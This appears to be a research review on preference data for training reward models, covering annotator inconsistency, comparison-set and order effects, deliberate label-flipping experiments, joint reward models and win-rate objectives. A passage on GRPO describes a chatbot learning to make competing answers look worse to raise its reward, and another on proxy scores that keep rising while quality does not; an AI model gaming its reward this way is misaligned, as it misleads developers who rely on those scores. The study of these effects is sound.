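*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the best available baseline for pairwise choices, with 68% agreement when people repeated comparisons after three days. With only 75 repeats, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because the repeats came from ten people. Reliably detecting a fall from 68% to 63% when the accompanying responses change would take about 1,400 repeats in each condition.

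People may also remember their first judgment and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were. To reduce the effect of memory, it waited a substantial time before repeating the question and reversed the order of the answers. It also included pairs of identical answers to check that people were paying attention. Reversing the order makes agreement between the two judgments more convincing, but it also adds a possible cause of any difference. An experiment on companions should therefore keep the order fixed or randomize it separately.

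Repeat ratings needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Their guidelines cover timing, wording and order, but not the other answers on the screen. A developer could change those answers in half of the repeats at little extra cost. These repeats would be enough to detect a shift of a few points in average ratings, but not a small fall in the consistency of choices.

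### The same greeting at 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used in AI training don't reflect a preference at all. Part of their evidence comes from people in PRISM who rated the same answer more than once. They started with pairs of ratings by the same person that were at least 15 points apart, and kept the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

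The researchers sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | 36.5 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the answer or the task | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
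| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | An answer agreeing with a remark about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers coded each case on five features, including the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content were classified as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from the coding, because they had judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that the classification is interpretive and that they can't observe what people were thinking.

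The 44 cases also can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers selected them for being large. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, looked at people who rated identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two related models gave the same reply. The median gap in their scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. The identical answers were nearly always on the same screen, so participants may have noticed them and matched the scores deliberately. Still, the result suggests that an imprecise slider can't explain gaps of 35 points.

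#### What was beside the repeated answers?

PRISM's opening screens never showed two answers from one model, so the identical answers must have come from different screens or from a later turn, when one model wrote both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues do not describe checking which of these happened, or what else the participant saw.

If the participant who rated the greeting three times opened three conversations with "Hello", the greeting almost certainly appeared beside replies from a different set of models each time. PRISM drew four of its 21 models at random for each opening prompt, so two screens that shared one model had a 1 in 1,140 chance of sharing the other three. A person who always likes a warm greeting could rate this one highly next to a garbled reply and poorly next to a friendlier one. Range-frequency theory predicts large swings when all the answers are alike, because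 people stretch a narrow range of quality across the whole scale. Nobody knows whether this happened, but the three scores are consistent with it.

Other cases probably came from a single screen. One participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies about investing. The same exchange is unlikely to have taken place in two conversations. The participant may have rated one copy and ignored the other, which is a simpler explanation than a missing preference. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, the score the software recorded if a participant didn't move the slider. Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples, four include a score of exactly 50, and the greeting is one of them.

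The gaps therefore can't be put down to absent preferences alone, because the data don't separate those from different companions, untouched sliders or inattention.

#### The harm labels that flip

The paper's most striking figure is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result comes from PluriHarms, which contains prompts but no chatbot answers, and the measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. For each person and each theme, such as child safety or privacy, the researchers calculated

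$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings}}.$$

They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

A low value on this measure needn't mean that someone is reliable, because prompts on the same theme can differ in severity. A person who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a request for stalking advice 95 has higher variance within the theme than someone who rates both 95. Removing the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove people who draw distinctions and keep those who treat a whole theme as dangerous, which would explain why the remaining ratings are harsher.

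According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Some of the flips probably come from using different people, regardless of how consistent they are. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. The result is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts, but it provides little evidence about comparison sets.

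### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

In a classic psychology experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were then handed the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had "chosen" it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, made the same swap with chatbot answers.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer alone and asked the worker to justify the choice. In four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer as if the worker had selected it. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none.

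That figure doesn't capture how much the written justifications varied. In 21% of the swapped trials, people defended the answer they hadn't chosen. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer for a fact missing from the one they had chosen. But in 34.5% of the swapped trials, people didn't object to the swap, yet their justification matched their original choice. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants may have noticed the change without thinking it worth reporting.

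The experiment doesn't show that comparison sets change choices, because participants saw both answers while deciding and the swap came only after they had chosen. Someone could make the same choice every time and still miss a swap afterwards, especially between two similar answers from an unfamiliar dataset. The 91% also doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's choices.

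Wu's result suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to detect context effects. If people can justify a choice they never made, they can probably justify one that depended on a weak companion, without mentioning the companion. This is an inference, since Wu didn't vary the companions, but it is another reason to prefer randomized experiments to annotators' own accounts.

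### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much label errors damage a reward model by training on the same Anthropic dataset with some of the labels reversed. The training set had 160,800 pairs, and the test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Wu had to flip about 16% of the labels to halve this margin for the small model and 33% for the larger one.

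Some shrinkage is exactly what the Bradley–Terry model should produce. If a share $s$ of the labels is flipped at random, a true win rate $p$ becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Flipping 10% of labels lowers a 75% win rate to 70%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 60%. The fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85 and then to 0.41. The better answer stays ahead until half of the labels are flipped. For win rates up to 95%, the formula predicts that flipping 15–25% of labels halves the gap. The small model fits that range, but the larger one kept more of its margin than the formula predicts.

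A developer can compensate for a uniformly smaller margin by lowering $\tau$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because halving every reward has the same effect on the training objective as doubling $\tau$. More data can make up for random flips. When a fraction $s$ of labels is flipped, each label on a close pair carries $(1-2s)^2$ as much information as it would without flips, so with 10% of labels flipped, about 1.6 times as many labels give the same precision.

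Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and accuracy is a poor guide to what has changed. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model's accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it ordered the answers differently from the model trained on the original labels in 11% of pairs. Many of these were presumably close calls, where the new order was right about as often as the old one. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

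To test whether the damage reached the answers a user would get, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then evaluated the selected answers with the model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were flipped, and with half of them flipped it did no better than choosing at random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. More worryingly, even the model trained on those labels gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

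#### Close pairs and clear pairs

Random flips affect every kind of pair equally. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels by choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. After the small-margin flips, the small model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% after the large-margin flips.

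This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a large loss and so a large update in the wrong direction. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what the model learns. That fits the earlier point that a model soon stops learning from easy pairs once it gets them right, but that point doesn't apply to a flipped easy pair, because the model's prediction no longer matches the label. Wu gives little detail about how the margins used for sorting were calculated, and tested only one dataset and one rate of targeted flipping, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

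### What this suggests for comparison-set effects

Nobody appears to have traced the effect of changing the other items in a comparison set from human choices through to a reward model's scores. Kern and colleagues' experiment with tweets showed that the effects of screen layout can carry over to models, but it changed how the questions were arranged, not the competing items. What follows is therefore an inference from Wu's results and the Bradley–Terry model.

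Context effects should also be concentrated in close pairs. Suppose a companion shifts the log-odds between two answers by 0.2. If the answers are evenly matched, the win rate moves from 50% to 55%, so about one label in 20 changes. If the better answer wins 95% of the time, only about one label in 100 changes. A shift of this size can flip the majority's choice only if the weaker answer already wins at least 45% of the time. If Wu's targeted result holds up, wrong labels do the most harm in these close pairs. The pairs also resemble the similar answers from a single chatbot that a reward model scores during reinforcement learning.

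However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while a shift of 0.2 changes at most one label in 20. An effect of that size is likely to do much less damage if its direction varies from pair to pair. It would then act like a low rate of random flipping, which shrinks the margins slightly, and more data can offset it.

The danger is greater if the direction of the effect correlates with some feature of the answers. For example, annotators might usually see bulleted answers beside dense blocks of text, and this contrast might raise the log-odds that they choose the bulleted answer by 0.2. A reward model could then fit the labels better by adding 0.2 to the score of any answer with bullets. It would apply that bonus even when all the candidates have bullets or when a user would have preferred a plain paragraph.

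Testing on comparisons from the same screens might not reveal the problem at all, because a model that has learned the bonus for bullets would predict those labels better than one that hasn't. Wu's test labels were untouched, so flipping the training labels lowered accuracy at least a little.

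## Should a reward model learn the effects and then remove them?

When annotators favor bulleted answers partly because they see them beside dense blocks of text, a standard reward model can only learn to score bulleted answers higher. If the model also took the other answer as input during training, it could attribute part of the increase to the contrast, and the developer could leave that part out when scoring new answers.

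More generally, the judgment of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in comparison set $S$ splits into two terms:

$$J(x,y,S) = r(x,y) + c(x,y,S).$$

Training fits both terms together. To score new answers, the developer either drops $c$ or sets $S$ to the same reference set for every answer.

*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) represents the context term simply, as a shift in the weight a chooser gives each feature of an option. The shift is an average over the options on offer, so any single option matters less in a large set. In the paper's restaurant example, a diner gives equal weight to price, speed and wine, but cares more about wine when the restaurants on offer are expensive and more about speed when they are cheap. A set of long chatbot answers might likewise increase the weight on brevity. To remove the effect, a developer would score every answer with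 the unshifted weights.

### Subtracting a known shift

In this example, annotators rate answer Q in two batches, one with weak answers and one with strong ones. P appears only in the weak batch and R only in the strong one.

| Answer | Weak batch | Strong batch | Average raw rating | Corrected to the strong batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 66 | – | 66 | 56 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| R | – | 64 | 64 | 64 |

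Q loses 10 points in the strong batch. If the batch affects every answer equally, P would have lost 10 points there too, so its corrected rating is 56. The raw averages put P first and R last, and the correction reverses the order. One shared answer is enough here only because the example has no noise. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 10, a shift estimated from one pair of ratings has a standard error of 14.

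Correcting to the weak batch instead would add 10 points to all three answers and not change their order. The choice of reference matters when a batch affects some answers more than others. If the strong batch lowers a short answer from 70 to 60 but a long one only from 66 to 64, the short answer scores higher in the weak batch and the long one in the strong batch. More data would make the estimates of both shifts more precise, but someone would still have to choose which batch to use as the reference.

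### Correcting for order

Wang and Pananjady designed an algorithm to correct for the caution that people showed early in their circle experiments. It inverts their formula for a cautious rater. For the $t$-th item, it finds the rank $r$, counted from the bottom of the items so far, that brings $r/(t+1)$ closest to the actual score. It then inserts the item at that rank.

In the earlier sequence of five circles, 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, the formula's scores wrongly ranked the last circle as the smallest. The algorithm places the first four in the order they appeared. The fifth circle's possible scores are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 5/6, and its score of 2/6 correctly places it second from the bottom.

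If raters follow the formula and there is no noise, the method always recovers the true order. Ranking by raw scores can leave items far from their true places, however long the sequence, and it does worst on the first item. Real scores contain noise. Wang and Pananjady prove that if the noise is at most $\delta$ on a 0–1 scale and the items are presented in random order, the method's average error in an item's position, as a share of the list's length, is at most a constant times $\delta$. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

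Experienced raters need less correction because they already know roughly what to expect. The algorithm accounts for this by treating the rater as having already seen $n_0$ items, which changes the formula to $r/(n_0+t+1)$. When $n_0$ is large, the corrected order is almost the same as the raw order.

The results on the circle data were mixed. When workers collectively saw every possible order of five circles, the raw scores already gave good rankings, and the algorithm corrected too much, especially with a small $n_0$. In the experiment with ten circles, the algorithm did badly with $n_0 = 0$ but beat the raw scores with $n_0 = 5$ or $10$. It also beat them in the experiment with the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 and a variant with the first and last circles swapped. The correction therefore seems to help more with awkward orders than with typical ones.

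The researchers could see which $n_0$ worked because they knew the circles' true sizes. For other tasks, they suggest having two people rate the same sequence and choosing the $n_0$ that makes their corrected rankings most similar, but leave the details to future work. They also advise against automatically replacing raw scores with corrected ones. A developer could instead recheck the answers where the two differ.

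### Correcting for related answers

The correction that Bakshi and colleagues fitted to Arena votes changes how steeply the odds of winning rise with the score gap, instead of adding a term to each answer's score. One version starts with a Bradley–Terry model that already includes ties and adds six parameters, which are a multiplier for decisiveness and another for the chance of a tie for each of three kinds of relationship between language models. Another version also has six parameters, but bases both quantities on how similar the answers are in wording, length and formatting. To remove the effect, the developer keeps the fitted scores and discards the multipliers.

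Both versions predicted held-out votes only slightly better than the plain model, whose log loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 1.05 per vote. On randomly held-out votes from 2023–24, the correction lowered log loss by 0.00096, or less than 0.1%. The tie terms alone lowered it by 0.00091. The decisiveness terms improved predictions of which of two related models would win, but the improvement wasn't detectable on votes cast later than the training data.

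More flexible models, with several extra parameters for each language model, lost accuracy on pairs that were not in their training data. They had to learn which pairs were exceptions from the votes alone, whereas the small corrections also used the language models' family relationships or the text of their answers.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether the correction carries over to new models by learning the multipliers from the 2023–24 votes, freezing them, and applying them to the 2025 release. The predicted odds between related models improved by 0.14 thousandths, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, so the test was inconclusive. The frozen family multipliers also tended to overcorrect, making the odds too one-sided where the plain model had made them too even.

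The family correction moved no model on the leaderboard by more than 8 Elo points (the rating unit borrowed from chess), and the rank correlation with the original order was 0.9999. The similarity correction moved some models by up to 21 points in the 2025 data. If any of these changes is worth adding to reward-model training, it is probably the better treatment of ties, which requires no theory of how one answer affects another.

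These corrections do have an advantage over throwing out suspect judgments, because they keep all the data and express the assumed bias as a number that other people can check.

### What two-answer screens cannot reveal

In the bullets example, no amount of data can separate how much annotators like bullets from the effect of contrast. Suppose that a bulleted answer beats a dense one by 0.3 in log-odds. Annotators' liking for bullets may account for all of it, or for only 0.1, with contrast adding the other 0.2. On a two-answer screen, bullets affect the choice only when one answer has them and the other doesn't, so the contrast is present whenever bullets matter, and both explanations predict the same votes.

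Some other variation, such as a third answer on the screen, has to separate a contrast effect from a plain preference for bullets. If the contrast effect is real, bullets should help an answer more when they make it stand out from two dense answers than when another answer also has bullets.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a related limit. In their model, each answer has an average appeal, and people who like one answer more than average may also like certain others more. With three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choices. Having people choose the best of three answers is enough to determine both, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale.

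The wedding toast example shows why. Suppose two funny toasts and a sentimental one are equally popular. People choosing between any two will split evenly, whether or not the same people like both funny toasts. When people choose among all three, the sentimental toast gets a third of the choices if tastes for the three are unrelated, but about 43% if tastes for the two funny toasts have a correlation of 0.8.

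The number of judgments needed to learn all the correlations grows with the square of the number of answers. Since nearly every chatbot answer is unique, a reward model would have to learn how correlations depend on the answers' features instead of estimating each correlation separately.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by using a person's ranking of four items to predict their choice between two others. In simulated data with strong correlations and equal averages, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while models trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real preferences were small. Accuracy rose from 66% with a standard choice model to 68% on one set of sushi rankings, and stayed at 61% on jokes. When trained on pairs, the correlated model found correlations that the data couldn't support, and it did slightly worse than the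 standard model on every real dataset.

Even a successful fit wouldn't prove that anyone's judgment had changed. In this model, people know how much they like each toast before they see the menu. The sentimental toast does better against two funny ones because of how tastes vary between people, so there is no bias in anyone's judgment to subtract.

### When the comparison set isn't random

To fit $c$, the developer needs a record of the comparison set, which the usual preference pair doesn't include. Even a complete record isn't enough if certain answers or people tend to appear with certain sets.

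*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines two San Francisco travel surveys in which people's choices seemed to depend on which other options they had. These apparent context effects were no longer significant when the analysis accounted for personal characteristics. Researchers had reconstructed each person's options from what they knew about that person, so people with different options also had different tastes. In data on hotel bookings, the context effects remained after similar adjustments. On Arena, people who ask for code see different answers from people who ask for poems, so a context term fitted to their votes could easily reflect differences between voters rather than context effects.

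Search engines have used this kind of split for longer. Two-tower models estimate a document's relevance from its content and add a separate term for its position on the page, since people click more on whatever is near the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) shows that the two terms can be separated only if documents swap positions or if documents in different positions have overlapping features. The paper's extended abstract reports that rankings got worse when the clicks came from a system that did not order documents at random. Part of the problem is that if a system always puts its best documents first, there is no data on how they would do lower down. But even when the terms are separable in principle, the system's ordering can distort a model that has the wrong form. The paper proposes reweighting the clicks to reduce this distortion.

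A developer who collects ratings in rounds faces the same problem if no answer appears in more than one round. If an old chatbot's answers average 60 in one round and a new one's average 60 in another, the new answers may be 20 points better but rated 20 points lower because their batch was stronger, or the two chatbots may be equally good.

#### Assuming the wrong set

The developer's record may also differ from the set of options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot watches someone buy an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. The robot assumes the shopper considered both, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

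In simulations of such mistakes, a robot inferred what a person valued from the route the person chose through a small grid. The robot's mistake about the available routes usually did little harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake tested. Mistakes also provably cancel out on average when the person would choose the same route from either set and the person's and robot's sets are as likely to be swapped as not. The worst losses came when the robot's set included the best route but the person's did not, and the person had also considered routes that the robot left out. In extreme cases, the robot can infer the opposite of the person's true preference.

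Chatbot comparisons are easier in one respect, because the screen shows which answers were available. But an annotator might skip the second half of a long answer, or compare both answers with a better one from ten minutes earlier. If training assumes the annotator read and rejected the whole long answer, the reward model could learn to penalize a good ending that the annotator didn't read.

### Models that keep the comparison

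Some recent models keep the context term and use the other answers when scoring, because their purpose is to compare the available candidates. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case to show why this is sometimes necessary. If the task is to pick the median, 5 is right in the set {2, 5, 8} and 2 is right in {2, 5, 1}. A model that scores each number alone must rank 2 and 5 the same way in both sets, so it can't be right in both.

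Most tasks aren't like that, and joint scoring had no general advantage on five benchmarks of practical decisions, such as which software tool to use. The best joint model was right 75.9% of the time on a test of whether the available functions could handle a request, compared with 60.9% for the best independent model. On another test, where the model chose among possible actions, independent scoring did better, with 62.6% against 41.6%. Li and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the response format, because one of the joint models answers with a letter and can be sensitive to the order of the options. In their artificial tasks, including the median, joint models learned to use the rest of the set when they were trained on examples of such tasks.

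Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a joint reward model for questions about images and videos. It reads all the answers in one sequence and gives each a score. With four answers, this is up to about four times faster than scoring them separately. With one base model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 64.8%, compared with 54.0% with separate scoring. With another base model, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring was more accurate on three of the six benchmarks. Each answer's score can depend on earlier answers but not later ones, so the team shuffled the order during training to limit position bias.

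*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered pairs of translations correctly 56.2% of the time when it scored each one alone and 70.1% when it judged the whole group. On a set of difficult idioms, slang and technical terms, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. Translations with serious errors could look fine until the judge saw a better one. But when it scored translations alone, the judge also gave many of them the same top score, and a tie counted as a mistake unless the true ranking was also tied, so some of the gain comes from having fewer ties. The team also trained two smaller models, which give a fairer comparison for reward modeling. The one that judged translations together reached 64.4%, slightly above the 62.1% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, although its lead on the difficult set was 15 points.

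Joint scores can cause trouble in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, examine what happens when one answer can change another's reward. They prove that the algorithm then pushes towards answers with a high value of

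$$\text{own reward} - \frac{1}{K-1} \times \text{total reward of the other answers},$$

where $K$ is the size of the group. With two answers, making the other one look two points worse is worth as much as being two points better. With eight, taking two points in total from the others is worth about 0.29 points. An independent reward model gives no such incentive, because an answer can't affect the scores of the others.

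Gao and colleagues tested rewards that depend on the group by design, such as a reward for matching the spread of human opinion on survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO moved towards the majority answer and raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49. An altered version that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group lowered the error to 0.08. They didn't test a reward model that judges the answers jointly, but *You Only Judge Once* did. Training with its joint model improved steadily, while training with the separate-scoring model was unstable and often failed to converge. Joint scoring therefore doesn't always harm training, but a developer who uses it should check whether the chatbot is learning to make competing answers look worse.

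### Which effects are worth keeping?

The word "context" can also mean the user's situation, which a reward model should take into account. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which changing the stated context reverses the preference, and trained a reward model that receives the context as input. The basic argument for removing the influence of the other answers on an annotator's screen is that, unlike the user's situation, they usually don't apply when someone uses the chatbot.

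The argument fails when another answer helps the annotator see something true. Suppose an explanation of a medicine leaves out a dangerous side effect. An annotator who sees the explanation alone rates it 80, and one who sees it beside a complete answer notices the omission and rates it 50. The explanation is missing the side effect in both cases, so 50 is the better score.

Now suppose another explanation, with nothing missing, falls from 80 to 70 only because the answer beside it is brilliant. A context term that depends only on the neighbor's quality would add the average drop, 20 points, to both ratings. The dangerous explanation would rise to 70, which hides most of the penalty for a real fault. The sound one would rise to 90, which is 10 points too high instead of 10 points too low.

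A developer could tell the two kinds of effect apart by having specialists carefully rate a sample of the answers, then checking whether strong neighbors move ordinary annotators' ratings towards or away from the specialists' ratings. If the ratings move closer, the neighbors are probably helping annotators notice real faults. The results may differ by subject, so the sample should cover several.

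Dropping the context term may amount to scoring each answer as though annotators had seen it alone, so the score would miss the omissions that they only notice by comparison. Comparing every candidate with the same reference set, including a thorough, checked answer, would keep those omissions reflected in the score. But the developer would have to decide what counts as thorough, and a good answer might lose points for taking a different approach.

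## Is it enough to average over comparison sets?

Averaging over comparison sets doesn't require a theory of how they change judgments. If an answer appears in many different sets, some will make it look better and others worse, and most of these shifts should cancel. This works only if the sets vary from one judgment to the next and don't depend on how good the answer is. Even then, the result is an average over a particular collection of other answers, and changing that collection can change the reward.

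### Separate orders and shared orders

Suppose the order of a batch shifts an answer's rating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, and annotators' individual errors have a standard deviation of 10. If 100 people rate the answer, the typical error of their average is

$$\text{one shared order:}\quad \sqrt{5^2 + 10^2/100} = 5.1$$

$$\text{separate random orders:}\quad \sqrt{(5^2 + 10^2)/100} = 1.1$$

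With 1,000 people, the error is 5.0 if everyone shares one order and 0.4 if each person gets a separate order, because the shift averages out only when the orders differ. A developer who can't give everyone a separate order can still use several. Four orders with 25 people each give an error of 2.7, much lower than with 1,000 people sharing one order.

The sets must also be unrelated to an answer's quality. Suppose strong neighbors lower a rating by 5 points, and good answers have strong neighbors 80% of the time while poor answers have them 20% of the time. Good answers then lose 4 points on average and poor ones lose 1, so the measured gap between them is 3 points too small, however many people rate them. This can easily happen when a screen shows two answers from the same chatbot, because a strong chatbot's answers usually have strong neighbors.

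### When each pair gets one judgment

Feedback datasets rarely contain 100 judgments of the same answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that often at most one user scores a given prompt and its answers. Any averaging therefore happens inside the reward model, across answers it treats as similar. If a thousand bulleted answers were each compared with a different answer, the model's estimate of the value of bullets is an average over those comparisons.

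Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to work out when this is safe. One condition, unconfoundedness, is that the answers people see are unrelated to their tastes. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained on the experts' choices would overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon. The condition is easy to violate when people write their own prompts, as they do on Arena and in PRISM.

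Another condition, latent sufficiency, is that some set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about the text that affects the reward. The model can then learn about a new answer from older ones with the same features. The last, latent positivity, is that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing, including combinations across the two answers in a pair. If only answers on professional topics are formal, the data can't separate the appeal of a formal tone from that of the topic. If the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, separating them is possible but takes much more data.

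If these conditions hold, and each recorded choice is the one the person would make for that pair, the average choice among pairs with the same features correctly predicts choices between new answers. The framework describes a choice by its prompt and two answers, so any influence from earlier items has to act as noise, which random ordering helps to ensure.

### An average over what?

Drawing an answer's neighbors at random still leaves open which answers to draw them from. In the two-group model from Xu and colleagues, the chatbot draws every answer on a menu independently, so an answer's neighbors don't depend on its kind. A reward model trained on menus of four can still favor the less popular kind. When it does, the trained chatbot's chance of giving the more popular kind falls to zero as the data grow.

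A developer can instead choose the comparison set openly and make it part of the reward's definition. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the preference for an answer $y$ over a whole distribution of answers $\mu$ as

$$w_\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

This is a win rate, so a value of 0.7 means that people prefer $y$ to a randomly drawn reference answer 70% of the time. The Borda count is the special case in which every answer is equally likely to be drawn.

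Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a training method based on this win rate, called identity preference optimization (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w_\mu(y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

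which is the usual RLHF objective with the win rate in place of the reward. Here $\mu$ can be any fixed source of answers. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), it is the starting chatbot $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself.

The choice of $\mu$ can decide which answer comes first. Take the earlier example in which 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Against an opponent drawn from A and B, A's win rate is 5 points higher than B's. Against C, it is 45 points lower, because B always beats C and A beats it only 55% of the time. If C makes up a share $c$ of the reference answers, A's lead is

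$$0.05(1-c) - 0.45c = 0.05 - 0.5c.$$

A therefore has a higher reward than B when C makes up less than 10% of the reference answers, and a lower reward when C makes up more.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the reversals can be much larger. In some cases, the best answer can land in any position except last, depending on $\mu$, even when majority votes put the answers in a consistent order. For any set of preferences in which one answer beats every other by a majority, some choice of $\mu$ puts that answer first. But no single $\mu$ does so for all such sets, so a developer can't choose a safe $\mu$ without knowing something about the preferences.

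The order is the same for every $\mu$ if, whenever answer X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition. The example doesn't, because B always beats C but A beats C only 55% of the time.

### When the chatbot moves away from its reference

Suppose a chatbot starts by giving answers A, B and C equally often. B has the highest win rate, 0.65 against 0.53 for A, so training shifts the chatbot towards B and away from C. If the developer then collects new comparisons of the chatbot's own answers, and C has fallen below 10% of them, A has the highest win rate and becomes the new target, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

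Munos and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model has this problem because it implicitly compares each answer with the ones it was trained on. A developer who collects new data from an updated chatbot therefore has to retrain the reward model from scratch. They propose instead training a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared in training, so a developer could use it to estimate win rates against any reference distribution. With limited data, its accuracy still depends on which pairs it was trained on. And if neighboring answers changed the annotators' choices, the model learns the changed choices however much data it has.

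Munos and colleagues' experiments on text summaries suggest that a fixed reference can also become too easy to beat. They trained one chatbot to beat the starting version and others to beat mixtures of the starting and current versions. When PaLM 2, a large language model, judged the summaries, the first chatbot beat the starting version 94% of the time, the lowest rate of any trained chatbot. It lost 84% of its comparisons with one of the chatbots trained against a mixture. A likely reason is that once nearly every answer beats the reference, the win rate gives little information about which answers are better. Munos and colleagues didn't tune the methods separately, and they present the results as a demonstration.

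Updating the reference has risks too. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds of IPO in which a share $\lambda$ of the comparison answers comes from the current chatbot and the rest from a fixed source. Suppose preferences run in a circle, so that each of three answers beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. If the penalty always refers to the original chatbot, the chatbot can keep cycling between the answers when

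$$\frac{a\lambda}{\tau} > \sqrt{3}.$$

Using the chatbot's own answers more heavily, or weakening the penalty $\tau$, makes cycling more likely. If the developer also resets $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the latest chatbot after every round, cycling occurs at any penalty. When the answers have a clear order, resetting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ eventually makes the chatbot give the top answer every time.

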